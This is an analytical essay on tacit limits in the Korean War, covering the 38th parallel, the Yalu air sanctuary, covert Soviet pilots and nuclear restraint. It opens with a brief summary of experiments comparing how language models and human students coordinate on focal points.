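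More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option anyway. Telling the models to answer as a person from Nottingham raised their scores to the human level or above, but those scores measure agreement among models. When the researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the Nottingham coordination index fell by 0.87 from the human score of 2.18, and it still fell by 0.49 when the model had the Nottingham instruction. Models can also agree with each other but not with people. When told to choose the option that differed most from the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States, whereas people had chosen Florida.

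The models did better in a version of the disc game in which both players lose 20% of the value of any disc they disagree about. Over ten games, two students together earned about 51 points, while a student and a model together earned about 61. When one side used a fixed rule that gave every disc to the nearer player, the joint total was 66 or 76, depending on which side used it.

These results matter if a government relies on an automated system to judge where a rival will stop. American and Chinese systems would probably come from different model families, and either might settle on a line that no human commander has in mind. It would be safer to tell such a system what the limit is than to let it work one out. The study did not test any military systems, and most of the detailed results come from open models much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Newer models may not make the same mistakes,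 but high agreement among models would not show that they agree with people.

### From students to states

The experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers moved the discs without changing the payoffs, and the players' choices changed. Historians can't test in the same way how the Yalu River affected the Korean War. But the percentages don't show how often governments will find a limit, because they depend on a small board with two discs and one clear cue.

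States have some advantages over the players in these experiments. The median student in the 2020 experiment took less than eight seconds over each choice and never found out what the other player had done. Governments can take days, and they can sometimes talk. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues gave players 90 seconds to bargain over the discs through a computer. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one backed down just before time ran out. The American Economic Association reports that the layout still had some influence. In one unbalanced layout, the player with the better discs nearby earned 10% more on average over 72 matches.

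Mistakes also have different consequences for the students than for armies. Two students who both give way get nothing, just like two who both insist. Two armies that both stop short of a river leave empty land between them. One may be tempted to advance, but the gap is usually less dangerous than a collision. On the other hand, the students all came from one university, and rival governments have much less in common.

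Robert Sugden, who worked on most of these experiments, suggests that the superpowers followed something like the near-disc rule in the Cold War. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. That may be right, but each superpower was also militarily stronger close to home. In the laboratory, a nearby disc is no easier to take than a distant one, so only the cue can explain why players prefer it. A river or border often also gives the defender a real advantage, so it is much harder to tell why an army stopped there.

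## Why did the ground war settle near the 38th parallel?

The 38th parallel is a better test of Schelling's idea than a river would be, because it gave a defending army no help. According to Slantchev's *Military Threats*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, thought the line had no military value. An army that halted there would have done so mainly because the line was conspicuous. But North Korea's army crossed it in June 1950, the UN's in October and China's at the turn of the year.

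Schelling wrote that the parallel seemed to have been "a powerful focus for a stalemate". He named the waist of the peninsula as the main alternative and thought it could serve as a recognisable stopping place, as a river can. In 1950, winning armies crossed both lines.

### North Korea crosses, June 1950

While American and Soviet troops occupied the two halves of Korea, an attack across the parallel would have been an attack on a great power. After they left, the parallel separated two Korean armies, and the United States had not promised to defend the South. According to Matray (2021), Truman wanted South Korea to become strong enough to defend itself so that he would not have to guarantee its security.

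Kim and Stalin therefore had good reason to expect the Americans to stay out, but Truman changed his policy once the invasion had begun.

On 25 June the Security Council called on North Korea to withdraw its forces to the 38th parallel, and at first the United States wanted no more than that.

### Washington debates the line

In July, American officials began to argue about whether their forces should stop at the parallel if they ever got back to it. George Kennan and Paul Nitze of the State Department wanted to stay south of it even if there were military reasons to cross, because the Soviet Union or China might intervene. Most other officials disagreed. Pentagon officials called the line a "geographical artificiality" in a memorandum, but they still expected the Soviets to care about it, conceding that stopping there was the course least likely to provoke them.

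Lay (1950) circulated a draft policy, *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea*, to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military affairs. Under the draft, MacArthur could send troops north of the 38th parallel to destroy the North Korean army if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea and neither country had announced that it would enter or threatened to resist. If either country occupied the North, he was to stay south of the parallel. The draft also barred him "in any circumstances" from using troops other than South Koreans near the Manchurian and Soviet borders. According to the draft, this restriction probably would not make intervention less likely, but it would lower the risk that an intervention would grow into a general war.

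Truman approved the final version, NSC 81/1, on 11 September. Slantchev concludes that a clear Chinese threat at that point would have kept the Americans south of the parallel. China made no such threat, probably because it still expected North Korea to win.

Four days later MacArthur landed at Inchon, and the North Korean army collapsed. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs sent him orders based on NSC 81/1, and a few days later George Marshall, the secretary of defense, told him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. South Korean troops crossed the parallel on 1 October. American troops followed on 7 October, the day the UN General Assembly endorsed a unified Korea. Most American officials expected China to stay out or to send only a token force.

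### Zhou Enlai's warning

China had begun to object by then. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported the South Korean crossing and a speech by Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister. Zhou said China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour.

On 3 October Zhou called in K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Two days later Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that Washington had heard China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. He asked the embassies for anything that might confirm this. The summary of the Chinese record in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) is vaguer. In that version China would "take charge of the issue"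 if the Americans crossed, and Zhou also wanted a peaceful settlement through the UN, with foreign troops leaving Korea first.

The warning proposed a limit with many of the qualities Schelling looked for. "No Americans north of the parallel" is simple, and it differs in kind from "a few Americans". Exempting South Koreans made sense because they had already crossed, and China would otherwise have had to act immediately or back down. But the exemption made the threat look less serious. Slantchev thinks Zhou included it because China had not yet decided to fight and wanted a way out.

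American officials had other reasons to suspect a bluff. A British diplomat had warned them that Panikkar was "volatile and an unreliable reporter". Two weeks earlier, Panikkar had reported Zhou as saying that China would stay out unless a world war began. China had complained openly to the UN when American planes bombed Manchuria by mistake, but it sent this much graver message through a go-between, which meant it could later deny it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the British that if the Chinese wanted to join the "poker game", they would have to put more on the table.

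The timing also seemed wrong for an intervention. China had not intervened while the UN army was trapped around Pusan, when it would have had the best chance of success, or straight after Inchon. British, Belgian and Swiss officials also doubted that China meant to start a major war. But some officials in Washington disagreed. Edmund Clubb, a China specialist in the State Department, wrote that nobody could safely treat the warning as a bluff, and Webb himself thought the only question was how far China would intervene.

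Truman and his advisers still thought a Chinese attack unlikely, but that explains only part of what happened next, because they had now also accepted the risk of one. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if he met Chinese forces anywhere in Korea, he should keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. A month earlier, a Chinese force in North Korea would have kept him south of the parallel.

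### The advance to the Yalu

MacArthur first planned to seal off the peninsula at the waist. He dropped the plan on 17 October, according to Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, which reproduces part of the U.S. Army's official history. His new objective lay 80 to 130 miles farther north and came within 40 miles of Manchuria, and only South Korean troops were to go beyond it. A week later he lifted that restriction and ordered his commanders to drive forward with all their forces.

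The Joint Chiefs objected only by asking MacArthur for his reasons. He answered that the South Koreans were too weak and too poorly led to take the border region alone. He also pointed out that the order of 27 September had kept foreign troops away from the border "as a matter of policy", which he did not regard as a ban. He said he had discussed the subject with Truman on Wake Island on 15 October, although nobody else there recorded any mention of it. The Joint Chiefs let his order stand.

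In under eight weeks, the restriction had weakened from "in any circumstances" to "as a matter of policy" and then been dropped. It was never likely to work as a tacit limit, because it existed in secret American orders that China could not rely on, and because "the area along the Manchurian border" had no obvious edge where both sides would expect the Americans to stop.

Chinese leaders were meanwhile struggling to decide whether to enter the war. By Slantchev's account, Mao won over the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 5 October and ordered mobilisation on the 8th. Stalin then withdrew a promise of air cover, and on the 12th the Politburo put off the crossing of the Yalu. On the 13th Mao decided to go in even without Soviet help. His troops began to cross within days. They moved only at night, and officers had orders to shoot any straggler who might give away their position.

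Schelling was puzzled that China hid its troops, since hidden troops cannot deter anyone. Slantchev argues that an announced Chinese army would have been an easy target for American aircraft. Once China had decided to fight, surprise mattered more to it than a last attempt at deterrence.

South Korean troops captured the first Chinese soldiers on 25 October, according to Korean War Online. The Chinese withdrew after sharp fighting, and a lull of a few weeks followed. Holmes (1950) reports in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* that on 22 November Britain's envoy in Beijing suggested a demilitarised zone in North Korea to the Chinese vice foreign minister. The envoy said this was only "his personal view", and the minister asked whether the suggestion was really unofficial.

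MacArthur began what he thought would be his final offensive two days later. His headquarters believed there were at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea, less than a quarter of the real number. He had told Truman at Wake Island that if the Chinese tried to intervene, "there would be the greatest slaughter".

### Would a halt have kept China out?

Many American scholars have attributed the Chinese attack to a failed signal. In their view, China would have accepted a line at the parallel and told the Americans so, but the Americans did not believe it. The political scientist Anne Sartori thinks American leaders understood China's threats but discounted them because China had already hurt its reputation by bluffing over Taiwan.

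Chen Jian, a historian who worked from Chinese sources, sees much less of a missed chance. He argues that Mao cared more about his revolutionary aims than about border security, and had already decided on war when Zhou spoke to Panikkar. If so, the warning was partly a cover for Chinese preparations, and an American halt would have changed little.

A telegram of 2 October in the Chinese archives, in which Mao tells Stalin that China will send troops, has been central to this dispute. But according to the Soviet ambassador's report of Mao's message that day, held in the Russian archives, Mao refused to intervene for now because the Politburo was divided. Slantchev thinks Mao never sent the telegram, and he uses the ambassador's report to argue that China's signals were unclear because its leaders had not decided what to do.

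Slantchev supports this with a mathematical model of military threats. One side decides whether to challenge the status quo, and the other decides how much force to commit to defending it. Neither knows exactly how much the other cares. He compares an open Chinese threat made around the time of Inchon with one made in early October. In the October version, North Korea's survival is worth between 10 and 25 to China on an arbitrary scale, but the Americans believe it is worth between 5 and 20.

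| | Around Inchon | Early October |
|---|---|---|
| UN troops | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Chinese and North Korean share of all troops, as the Americans saw it | 66% | 57% |
| Actual share | 69% | 64% |
| How much the Americans thought China cared | Moderately | Little |
| Political cost to Truman of backing down | Moderate | High |
| Predicted chance that the Americans cross anyway | 0% | About 90% |
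| Predicted chance of war | 0% | About 80% |

Slantchev chose this case to illustrate his theory, so he does not call it a test, and the exact percentages are not very reliable. The balance of troops can't explain the contrast by itself. He calculates that in October China would have needed a share of at least 70% to have much chance of deterring the Americans, so even its September share of 69% would have fallen short. The result therefore depends heavily on his estimates of what the Americans believed and how much backing down would have hurt Truman. Those estimates are plausible, but historians could reasonably choose different ones.

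The timing of Mao's decision suggests that an American halt at the parallel had a better chance of keeping China out of the war than a later halt at the waist. In the first days of October the Politburo was split, so a halt at the parallel might well have strengthened the members who wanted to stay out. A halt at the waist two weeks later probably would not have brought peace. Mao's mid-October plan was to hold a defensive perimeter if the UN army attacked it and otherwise to prepare a counteroffensive, so a pause would have given him time to get ready.

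### China crosses, winter 1950–51

In December, as the UN army retreated below the parallel, a group of Asian and Arab governments appealed to China to stop at the line. Zhou replied publicly that the Americans had obliterated the line by crossing it themselves. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese troops, wanted to rest them before going farther, but Mao ordered him across because he thought a halt at the parallel would suit the Americans, who needed time to regroup.

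Mao had reason to expect more from another victory. Chinese leaders believed that the United States would not negotiate over Korea, Taiwan or China's seat in the UN until it had suffered a serious defeat, and it had just suffered one. China rejected every cease-fire proposal that winter that did not meet its terms, according to Korean War Online. But the Chinese offensive ran out of strength south of Seoul, and the UN army fought its way back north.

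All three crossings fit a simple calculation. Suppose an army that crosses a line gains *G* if the enemy gives way and loses *L* if the enemy resists, which happens with probability *q*. The army does better by crossing if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, which means *q* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, it should stop when it thinks resistance is more likely than not. A conspicuous line can help stop an army because both sides expect resistance there, which raises *q*.

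Kim crossed because he thought *q* was low. In October 1950 American officials thought it was fairly low too, and MacArthur expected to win even if China fought. *L* is negative for an army with that expectation, because even a contested advance leaves it better off, so a salient line won't stop it whatever the value of *q*. Mao was in much the same position at the end of December. By the summer of 1951 each side had learned how heavy its losses would be if it advanced further.

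### Where the armistice put the line

The UN army crossed the parallel again in the spring of 1951, but this time it did not head for the Yalu. In April General Ridgway approved an attack that would put the eastern quarter of the front well north of the parallel, according to Korean War Online. A US directive in the State Department's published records set the UN commander a new minimum aim, a northern boundary for South Korea that would be easy to administer and defend and "in no case south of the 38th parallel".

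In June 1951 the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Jacob Malik, proposed a cease-fire with both armies pulling back from the 38th parallel. Acheson had already said in public that a settlement near it would be acceptable. Both sides had thus mentioned the same line, which was famous and had been the pre-war boundary, so Schelling's theory would seem to predict a quick agreement.

The communist delegation proposed the parallel when the armistice talks opened in July 1951. The UN delegation refused and at first asked for a line well north of the front, arguing that it deserved land in exchange for ending its air and naval attacks. The argument lasted until 27 November, with a break of two months. Both sides then dropped their proposals and settled on the line of contact between the armies, with a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide. That agreement was to lapse if no armistice was signed within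 thirty days. None was, so the final line followed the front in July 1953.

Schelling's theory can accommodate this result, but only after the fact. The line of contact was also unique, since it was the only line that required neither army to give up ground. Knowing only that negotiators look for a conspicuous line, one could not have predicted whether they would choose the parallel or the line of contact. Military strength explains the choice better. The UN army held more land north of the parallel than it had lost south of it, and much of the northern land was hilly and easier to defend.

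The front may also have settled near the parallel for reasons unrelated to the line's fame. The parallel cuts Korea roughly in half. The UN army grew weaker as it moved away from Pusan, and the Chinese grew weaker as they moved away from the Yalu, with American aircraft attacking their supply lines. Two armies of roughly equal strength would probably have stalled somewhere in the middle even if nobody had drawn a line there.

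Exhaustion is only part of the explanation. James Van Fleet, who commanded the UN army in the field, later said that he could have kept advancing in June 1951. Whether or not he was right, Washington did not want him to try. With the front near the parallel, Truman could tell his allies that the UN had repelled the invasion, as it had set out to do in June 1950. That would have been harder to claim if the line had been thirty miles farther south.

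## Why did the air war stop at the Yalu River?

Armies crossed the 38th parallel four times in the first year of the war, but the United States never authorised its airmen to cross the Yalu. American bombers burned most of Sinuiju, a town on the Korean bank, while enemy fighters kept taking off from An-tung on the opposite bank. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling called the Yalu "doubly distinctive" because it was both a river and a national border. Bombers can fly over a river, so terrain can't explain this limit as it might explain where an army halted.

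### What the sanctuary protected, and what it cost

China was sending troops into Korea from Manchuria. On 3 November 1950 MacArthur's intelligence chief estimated that 316,000 regular Chinese soldiers were there, most of them near the Yalu crossings, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history. Anti-aircraft guns on the Chinese bank had been firing at UN planes south of the river since mid-August, and by late October they had shot one down.

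The airfields mattered more as the war went on. In both world wars, American fighter pilots had attacked enemy aircraft over the enemy's own bases, but in Korea they had to wait south of the Yalu. *Within Limits* (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), a short official history of the U.S. Air Force in the war, describes how F-86 Sabre jets arrived near the river in groups of four, five minutes apart, with enough fuel to stay for about twenty minutes. Pilots of the Soviet-built MiG-15 could watch from Manchuria, choose when to attack, and return there if the fight went badly. In one week of October 1951, MiGs shot down five B-29 bombers, and the Americans switched their B-29s to night bombing, which was safer but less accurate.

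The UN side could tolerate these disadvantages. The Air Force credited its Sabre pilots with shooting down 792 MiGs and attributed the loss of 76 Sabres to MiGs. Claims of aircraft shot down are usually too high, but Thompson and Nalty also report that UN troops could fight without fear of air attack. China eventually had up to 1,000 jet fighters, three times the peak number of Sabres, but seldom got them past the north-western corner of Korea.

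### The Korean end of the bridges

On 5 November 1950, with Chinese troops already fighting in Korea, MacArthur ordered a two-week bombing campaign. He told General George Stratemeyer, his air commander, to destroy the Korean ends of all the bridges from Manchuria, and every factory, town and village between the front and the Yalu. But he spared the hydroelectric plants and the port of Rashin, near the Soviet border, and he forbade his crews to violate the frontier or to bomb targets close to it that they could not see.

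MacArthur's headquarters mentioned the plan to Washington only as a routine matter. Stratemeyer thought it deserved more attention and sent the Air Force his own message, which arrived about three and a half hours before the bombers were due to take off. Dean Rusk of the State Department pointed out that the United States had promised to consult Britain before taking any action that might involve attacks on Manchuria. He also worried that bombs on Chinese soil would ruin a planned UN resolution, and that China might invoke its defence treaty with the Soviet Union. Truman said he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's troops were in immediate and serious danger. Eighty minutes before takeoff, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border.

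MacArthur answered that Chinese troops were pouring over the bridges and threatened to destroy his command. He warned of "a calamity of major proportion" and asked that Truman see his protest personally. This surprised Washington, because two days earlier he had advised against hasty conclusions about what China was doing. Truman gave way, and the new order, which appears in the State Department's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East*, let MacArthur bomb targets near the frontier, including Sinuiju and the "Korean end of Yalu bridges". It excluded dams and power plants on the river and required "extreme care" to stay out of Manchurian territory and airspace. The Joint Chiefs explained that keeping the fighting local was a vital interest of the United States.

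The border ran along the river, so the order to attack only the Korean end of the bridges kept the rule "no attacks on China" free of exceptions. The restriction made little military sense, since breaking a bridge anywhere stops the traffic. But an exception for bridges would have raised the question of why the guns beside them, or the railway behind them, should be safe.

General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the B-29s, later told the Senate that the rule barred his crews from flying over "an inch" of Manchuria. The Yalu bends sharply before An-tung, so only one straight course to the main bridges avoided Chinese territory. Chinese gunners worked out that course and placed their batteries along it. Enemy fighters flew beside the bombers on the far side of the river, climbed to about 30,000 feet, and dived across just before the crews released their bombs.

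On 8 November, 70 B-29s dropped more than 500 tons of incendiary bombs on Sinuiju and destroyed about 60% of it. Nine more aimed at the bridges and missed. By the end of the month American aircraft had cut four of the twelve bridges across the Yalu and the Tumen, the river that forms the rest of Korea's northern border. The Yalu then froze in many places, and Chinese engineers built floating bridges across other stretches.

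Without the restriction, the bombers could have approached from any side and attacked the guns. That would probably have helped, but it might not have stopped the Chinese offensive. By Thompson and Nalty's figures, as many as 180,000 of the 300,000 Chinese troops who took part were already in Korea a week before the first raid. The Air Force's available guided bombs were also too small to bring down such solid bridges.

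### Hot pursuit

On 7 November MacArthur complained that the rules gave enemy aircraft "a complete sanctuary" once they crossed the river. He did not specifically ask to follow them, but the Joint Chiefs proposed to let his pilots chase attackers six or eight miles into Manchuria. Marshall approved. He later testified that Acheson and Truman agreed with him, but none of them wanted to act before consulting the other countries with forces in Korea.

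Acheson told his ambassadors to ask other governments about the plan. Johnson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that a French diplomat called at the State Department on 16 November to find out whether France was being consulted or just informed. He could not suggest a UN procedure that would solve the problem, but he said Paris was very concerned, and the next day he confirmed that this was his government's official view. Every other government the Americans approached also opposed the plan. One American ambassador expected the members of the Atlantic alliance to dissociate themselves from the United States if it went ahead, and Washington shelved it.

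Hot pursuit would also have been a poor limit in Schelling's terms. Nothing on the ground marked a line eight miles inside Manchuria, and a pilot closing on a damaged MiG would have had good reason to fly past it. The Chinese could not have told a chase from the start of an attack on their airfields.

American officials wanted to reassure China without limiting their own military options. When France proposed a UN resolution declaring the Chinese border "inviolate", the Joint Chiefs objected because American forces might have to operate across it. Marshall agreed to some form of reassurance but insisted that the UN should not affirm a sanctuary for attacking aircraft, even by implication. The United States and five other countries nevertheless included the word "inviolate" in the draft they submitted to the Security Council on 10 November, but the Soviet Union vetoed the draft.

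On 16 November Truman declared that the United States had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China". Three days earlier, Acheson had cabled London about hot pursuit. The sanctuary was therefore an American policy that Washington could revoke, and China had no binding promise to rely on. Truman's assurance did not persuade China to stop fighting, and the main Chinese offensive began nine days later.

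### The power station at Suiho

The hydroelectric plant at Suiho stood on the Yalu, 3,000 feet from Manchuria according to Time, and supplied both North Korea and Manchuria. In early November 1950 the radio station at Sinuiju announced that the first Chinese "volunteers" had come to protect the hydroelectric zone. The Joint Chiefs thought a clear guarantee for the power stations could test this claim. The guarantee ought to satisfy China if it only wanted to protect its electricity, so a rejection would probably mean that China had another aim.

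The Suiho plant was not attacked for two years. General Mark Clark, who took over the UN command in May 1952, wanted to use air power to break the deadlock in the armistice talks, and Truman agreed to add Suiho to the targets. The order of 19 June, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises, still prohibited attacks on Manchuria and any operation within 12 miles of Soviet territory. From 23 June, American aircraft flew more than 1,200 sorties against 17 generating plants and wrecked 11 of them. North Korea lost nearly all its electricity for two weeks, and Manchuria lost almost a quarter of its supply.

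About 250 MiGs were based at An-tung, less than 40 miles away, but none defended the plant. Most flew deeper into Manchuria, as if their pilots expected an attack on the airfield. The CIA's *The Yalu Bombings* suggested that many of the pilots were beginners and that their commanders may have feared heavy losses. China did not retaliate by bombing a target it had previously spared. The raid did not advance the armistice talks, and it may have done less lasting damage at Suiho than the attacking pilots thought. The CIA (1952) reported that the generators deep inside the dam had survived and that the plant might be back to its old output by 23 August.

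The loudest reaction came from America's allies, above all Britain. State Department records show that nobody had told the British defence minister, even though he was in Washington at the time. When Clark asked that August to bomb other targets near the border, the State Department agreed on condition that the British be told two or three days beforehand and that the raids get little publicity.

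The Americans had surrounded the border with extra restrictions, and most of these did not last.

| Restriction | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No bombing within five miles of Manchuria | The Joint Chiefs imposed it and relaxed it on the same day, 6 November 1950 |
| No bombing of Rashin, within 20 miles of Soviet territory | Truman allowed a raid in August 1951 |
| No bombing of power plants on the Yalu | Truman allowed it in June 1952 |
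| No operations within 12 miles of Soviet territory | The rule stayed, but officials agreed in 1952 to allow targets 10.7 miles away |
| No attacks on China or the Soviet Union | Nobody lifted it |

Schelling's theory would predict this pattern, since a border differs in kind from a belt of five or twelve miles beside it. But officials wanted the belts partly to prevent navigation errors and partly to avoid provoking China into the war, and the second reason mattered much less once China was fighting. The Americans might therefore have dropped the belts just as quickly even if they had been easy to recognise.

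### Ships, Japan and Pusan

In return, according to Schelling, the communist side made no air attacks on American ships at sea, bases in Japan or anything in South Korea. This is not quite right for the first week of the war, because North Korean fighters strafed the airfield at Suwon, south of Seoul, on 28 June 1950 and destroyed or damaged three American aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War Korea, 1950-53* records another attack on Suwon the next day, with bombing as well as strafing.

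After that summer North Korea had few aircraft left to hold back. China had many more, but most were short-range MiGs that could not reach Pusan from Manchuria. They would have needed airfields farther south, in Korea, and American bombers kept attacking those. So the safety of Pusan is weak evidence of Chinese restraint.

The Soviet Union had more choice. A State Department telegram of November 1952 about Soviet flights over Japan, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Japan*, describes an order to intercept Soviet military aircraft there and destroy them if they committed hostile acts or ignored signals to land. Soviet pilots could evidently reach Japan, but they did not attack its bases. American aircraft carriers operating in the Sea of Japan, which also borders the Soviet Union, were also unharmed. In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs thought that the enemy could drive the UN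 army out of Korea only with the help of Soviet air and naval forces, and that help on such a scale would mean a world war had begun.

Fear of retaliation helped keep both sides within the limit. Thompson and Nalty think the Truman administration would almost certainly have bombed the Manchurian airfields if China had used them for an air offensive against UN forces. Truman and his advisers discussed the danger of such an offensive on 28 November 1950, as their army was retreating. They also knew they had a lot to lose, because so much of their army's equipment passed through one port.

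### Breaches that did not end the limit

American aircraft had attacked Chinese or Soviet territory three times before the bridge raids began. On 27 August 1950 two pilots mistook the airfield at An-tung for the one at Sinuiju and strafed it. On the night of 22 September a B-29 crew bombed An-tung's railway yard. The most dangerous mistake came on 8 October, when two lost F-80 pilots repeatedly strafed a Soviet air base in Siberia. The Air Force court-martialled the two pilots, who were acquitted, and moved the commander of their fighter group to a headquarters job.

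Neither China nor the Soviet Union used any of these attacks as an excuse to widen the war, though the Army history points out that either could have. In the *Arms and Influence* extracts, Schelling distinguishes between responding to a breach because it changed the military situation and responding to punish it and restore the rule. A few damaged aircraft or rail wagons gave nobody a military reason to respond, and a protest was enough to reassert the rule. No further raids followed on the same targets, so the attacks also looked like the mistakes they were.

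Stalin's wish to avoid an open war with the United States probably mattered even more in October. A Soviet leader looking for a pretext for war could have used the same incident as one.

Protests also gave the Americans a chance to find out what their own pilots had done. In November 1951 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko gave Cumming, an American diplomat in Moscow, a note about an alleged violation. Cumming accepted it with reservations because the matter might belong to the UN. The next day the Defense Department asked General Ridgway's headquarters to investigate quickly and establish whether the aircraft had been on a UN or an American mission.

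Some later breaches were deliberate. Fighter pilots chased MiGs across the Yalu against orders, in effect carrying out the hot pursuit that the allies had rejected. But a pilot who hides his crossing from his superiors does not commit his government to anything, and China did not have to treat his flight as a new American policy. If the United States had announced a right of pursuit, China would have had to accept it or resist.

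### The secret Soviet air war

The Soviet Union broke a limit on a much larger scale when it sent its pilots into combat in disguise. Some wore North Korean uniforms, and the first MiGs that attacked American planes, on 1 November 1950, carried Chinese markings.

Officials in Washington knew that Soviet pilots were flying MiGs in the war and helped keep it secret. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, notes that the Soviet side of the story emerged in the early 1990s, from archives and interviews with former pilots. American intelligence documents later showed the American role in the secrecy. The Army's official history describes the MiGs as "presumably piloted by Chinese pilots".

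The political scientist Austin Carson wrote about this shared silence in an article and later in a book, *Secret Wars*. According to War on the Rocks (2019), Carson thinks most attempts to conceal a foreign intervention fail to fool the enemy, because the countries fighting usually know who is involved. The secrecy mostly affects the public. He borrows a term from theater and calls the hidden part of a war "the backstage".

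Carson (2016) argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* that secrecy can create lasting limits. If the Soviet Union had announced that its pilots were shooting down Americans, Truman would have faced demands to bomb the pilots' airfields, and refusing would have made him look weak at home and to his allies. If he had agreed, Stalin would have had to choose whether to bomb American bases in Japan. While the pilots stayed secret, Truman could fight them over North Korea and leave their bases alone without having to explain why. Exposing them would have brought on the demands to bomb, so he had a reason to protect Stalin's secret.

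ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises Carson as arguing that other states may take the secrecy of an intervention as a sign that it will remain limited. A government that planned to conquer the whole peninsula would have little reason to dress its pilots in another country's uniform. American officials could see that the Soviet Union had entered the war and that it was trying to keep its role secret.

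Secrecy also restricted what Soviet pilots could do. One prisoner or body in UN hands could have exposed the whole operation, which helps explain why Moscow kept its fighters over communist-held land and away from the Yellow Sea. A bombing raid on Pusan would have been very hard to hide. Hiding a breach can therefore preserve a limit. The Soviet Union broke the rule against sending its forces into the war, but because Moscow and Washington both acted in public as though it had not, Soviet participation stayed limited enough to deny.

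Carson found similar behaviour in the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, according to the Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided to give the Afghan rebels more advanced weapons, but it still concealed some of its activities to keep the war from spreading.

There may have been other reasons for the silence. Publishing the evidence could have revealed how American intelligence had obtained it. Secrecy also let Stalin present the Soviet Union as an outsider, which was useful when its ambassador proposed a cease-fire in June 1951. These motives are compatible with the fear of escalation that Carson describes, but they make it hard to say how much that fear contributed to the secrecy. Nobody knows what an American president would have done if the story had come out in 1951, because the United States kept the secret for about half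 a century, according to Lawfare.

Schelling's river works as a limit because both sides can see it and know that the other sees it. In Carson's account, though, the limit on Soviet participation depended on both governments knowing about that participation while their publics did not. Such an arrangement is fragile, because a journalist or a captured pilot could expose it and end it even if both governments wanted it to continue.

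### MacArthur's case for a wider war

MacArthur wanted to end the sanctuary. He had proposed the attacks and the use of Nationalist troops in December 1950, and Slantchev also lists a naval blockade of China and the bombing of its industry among the measures he wanted. During the retreat from the Yalu, the Joint Chiefs had considered a similar strategy, but only as a last resort if the Chinese overran Korea. By March 1951 the UN army was advancing again and Truman was preparing to offer negotiations.

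MacArthur learned of the offer in advance and wrecked it with a declaration in which he in effect told China to choose between surrender and defeat. On 24 March Truman reminded him of a standing order against unauthorised public statements on the war. By then MacArthur had written to Joseph Martin, a Republican congressman who had asked for his views. In the letter he put Asia ahead of Europe and wrote that there was "no substitute for victory". Martin released it on 5 April. Truman ordered MacArthur's recall four days later, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs.

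MacArthur had a right to advise a wider war and had done so for months. Truman dismissed him for campaigning publicly against the government's policy with the help of its opponents in Congress. The campaign also put the limit at risk, because an enemy who hears the president offer talks and the commander threaten to carry the war into China does not know which of them to believe.

Two Senate committees then held hearings on American policy in the Far East. MacArthur told them that the country could choose surrender, stalemate or victory. He argued that a stalemate would kill many Chinese soldiers, but that American losses would also mount and the war would become less popular. He was right about the losses, since the war lasted another two years. His plan for victory was less convincing, because it relied on Nationalist troops in whom the Joint Chiefs had little confidence and would have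 given China and the Soviet Union a reason to stop sparing Pusan and Japan.

The Joint Chiefs supported Truman. They testified that a war in China would tie down forces the United States needed to defend Europe, and so would mainly benefit the Soviet Union. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said his "shoestring air force" could devastate China's cities, but that its losses would leave it unable to deter the Soviet Union. He was also asking for a larger budget, so he had an interest in making the Air Force sound overstretched.

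Marshall, Vandenberg and Acheson also testified about the hot pursuit plan. Chinese officials who followed the hearings could learn that America's leaders had been willing to send fighters into Manchuria and that allied objections had stopped them. This was useful to Beijing but only partly reassuring, because it meant the sanctuary depended on the opinions of governments such as Britain's and France's.

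The committees, which had Democratic majorities, voted along party lines to endorse the administration's policy. Crowds had welcomed MacArthur home, but in Thompson and Nalty's account few Americans supported his plan to expand the war. This is some evidence against Carson, since a public that didn't want a wider war might not have forced Truman to escalate. But Americans formed that opinion without knowing that Soviet pilots were shooting down American airmen.

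## Why were nuclear weapons not used in Korea?

American leaders considered using nuclear weapons several times during the Korean War, and no single reason explains why they never did. Their generals saw few good targets for an atomic bomb in Korea and better ones in Manchuria, but attacks there could have brought in the Soviet Union and driven away America's allies. Many people also thought of the bomb as a different kind of weapon, so using it would have hurt officials politically, even those who disagreed. Even so, in May 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers settled on a plan that relied on atomic weapons, in case the armistice talks failed. The two sides signed an armistice two months later, so he never had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

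### Truman's press conference

American diplomats were already studying the possible use of the atomic bomb when the first Chinese troops appeared in Korea. On 9 November 1950 they produced a three-page memorandum, the US State Department's *Questions to be Considered Regarding Possible U.S. Use of the Atomic Bomb* (1950).

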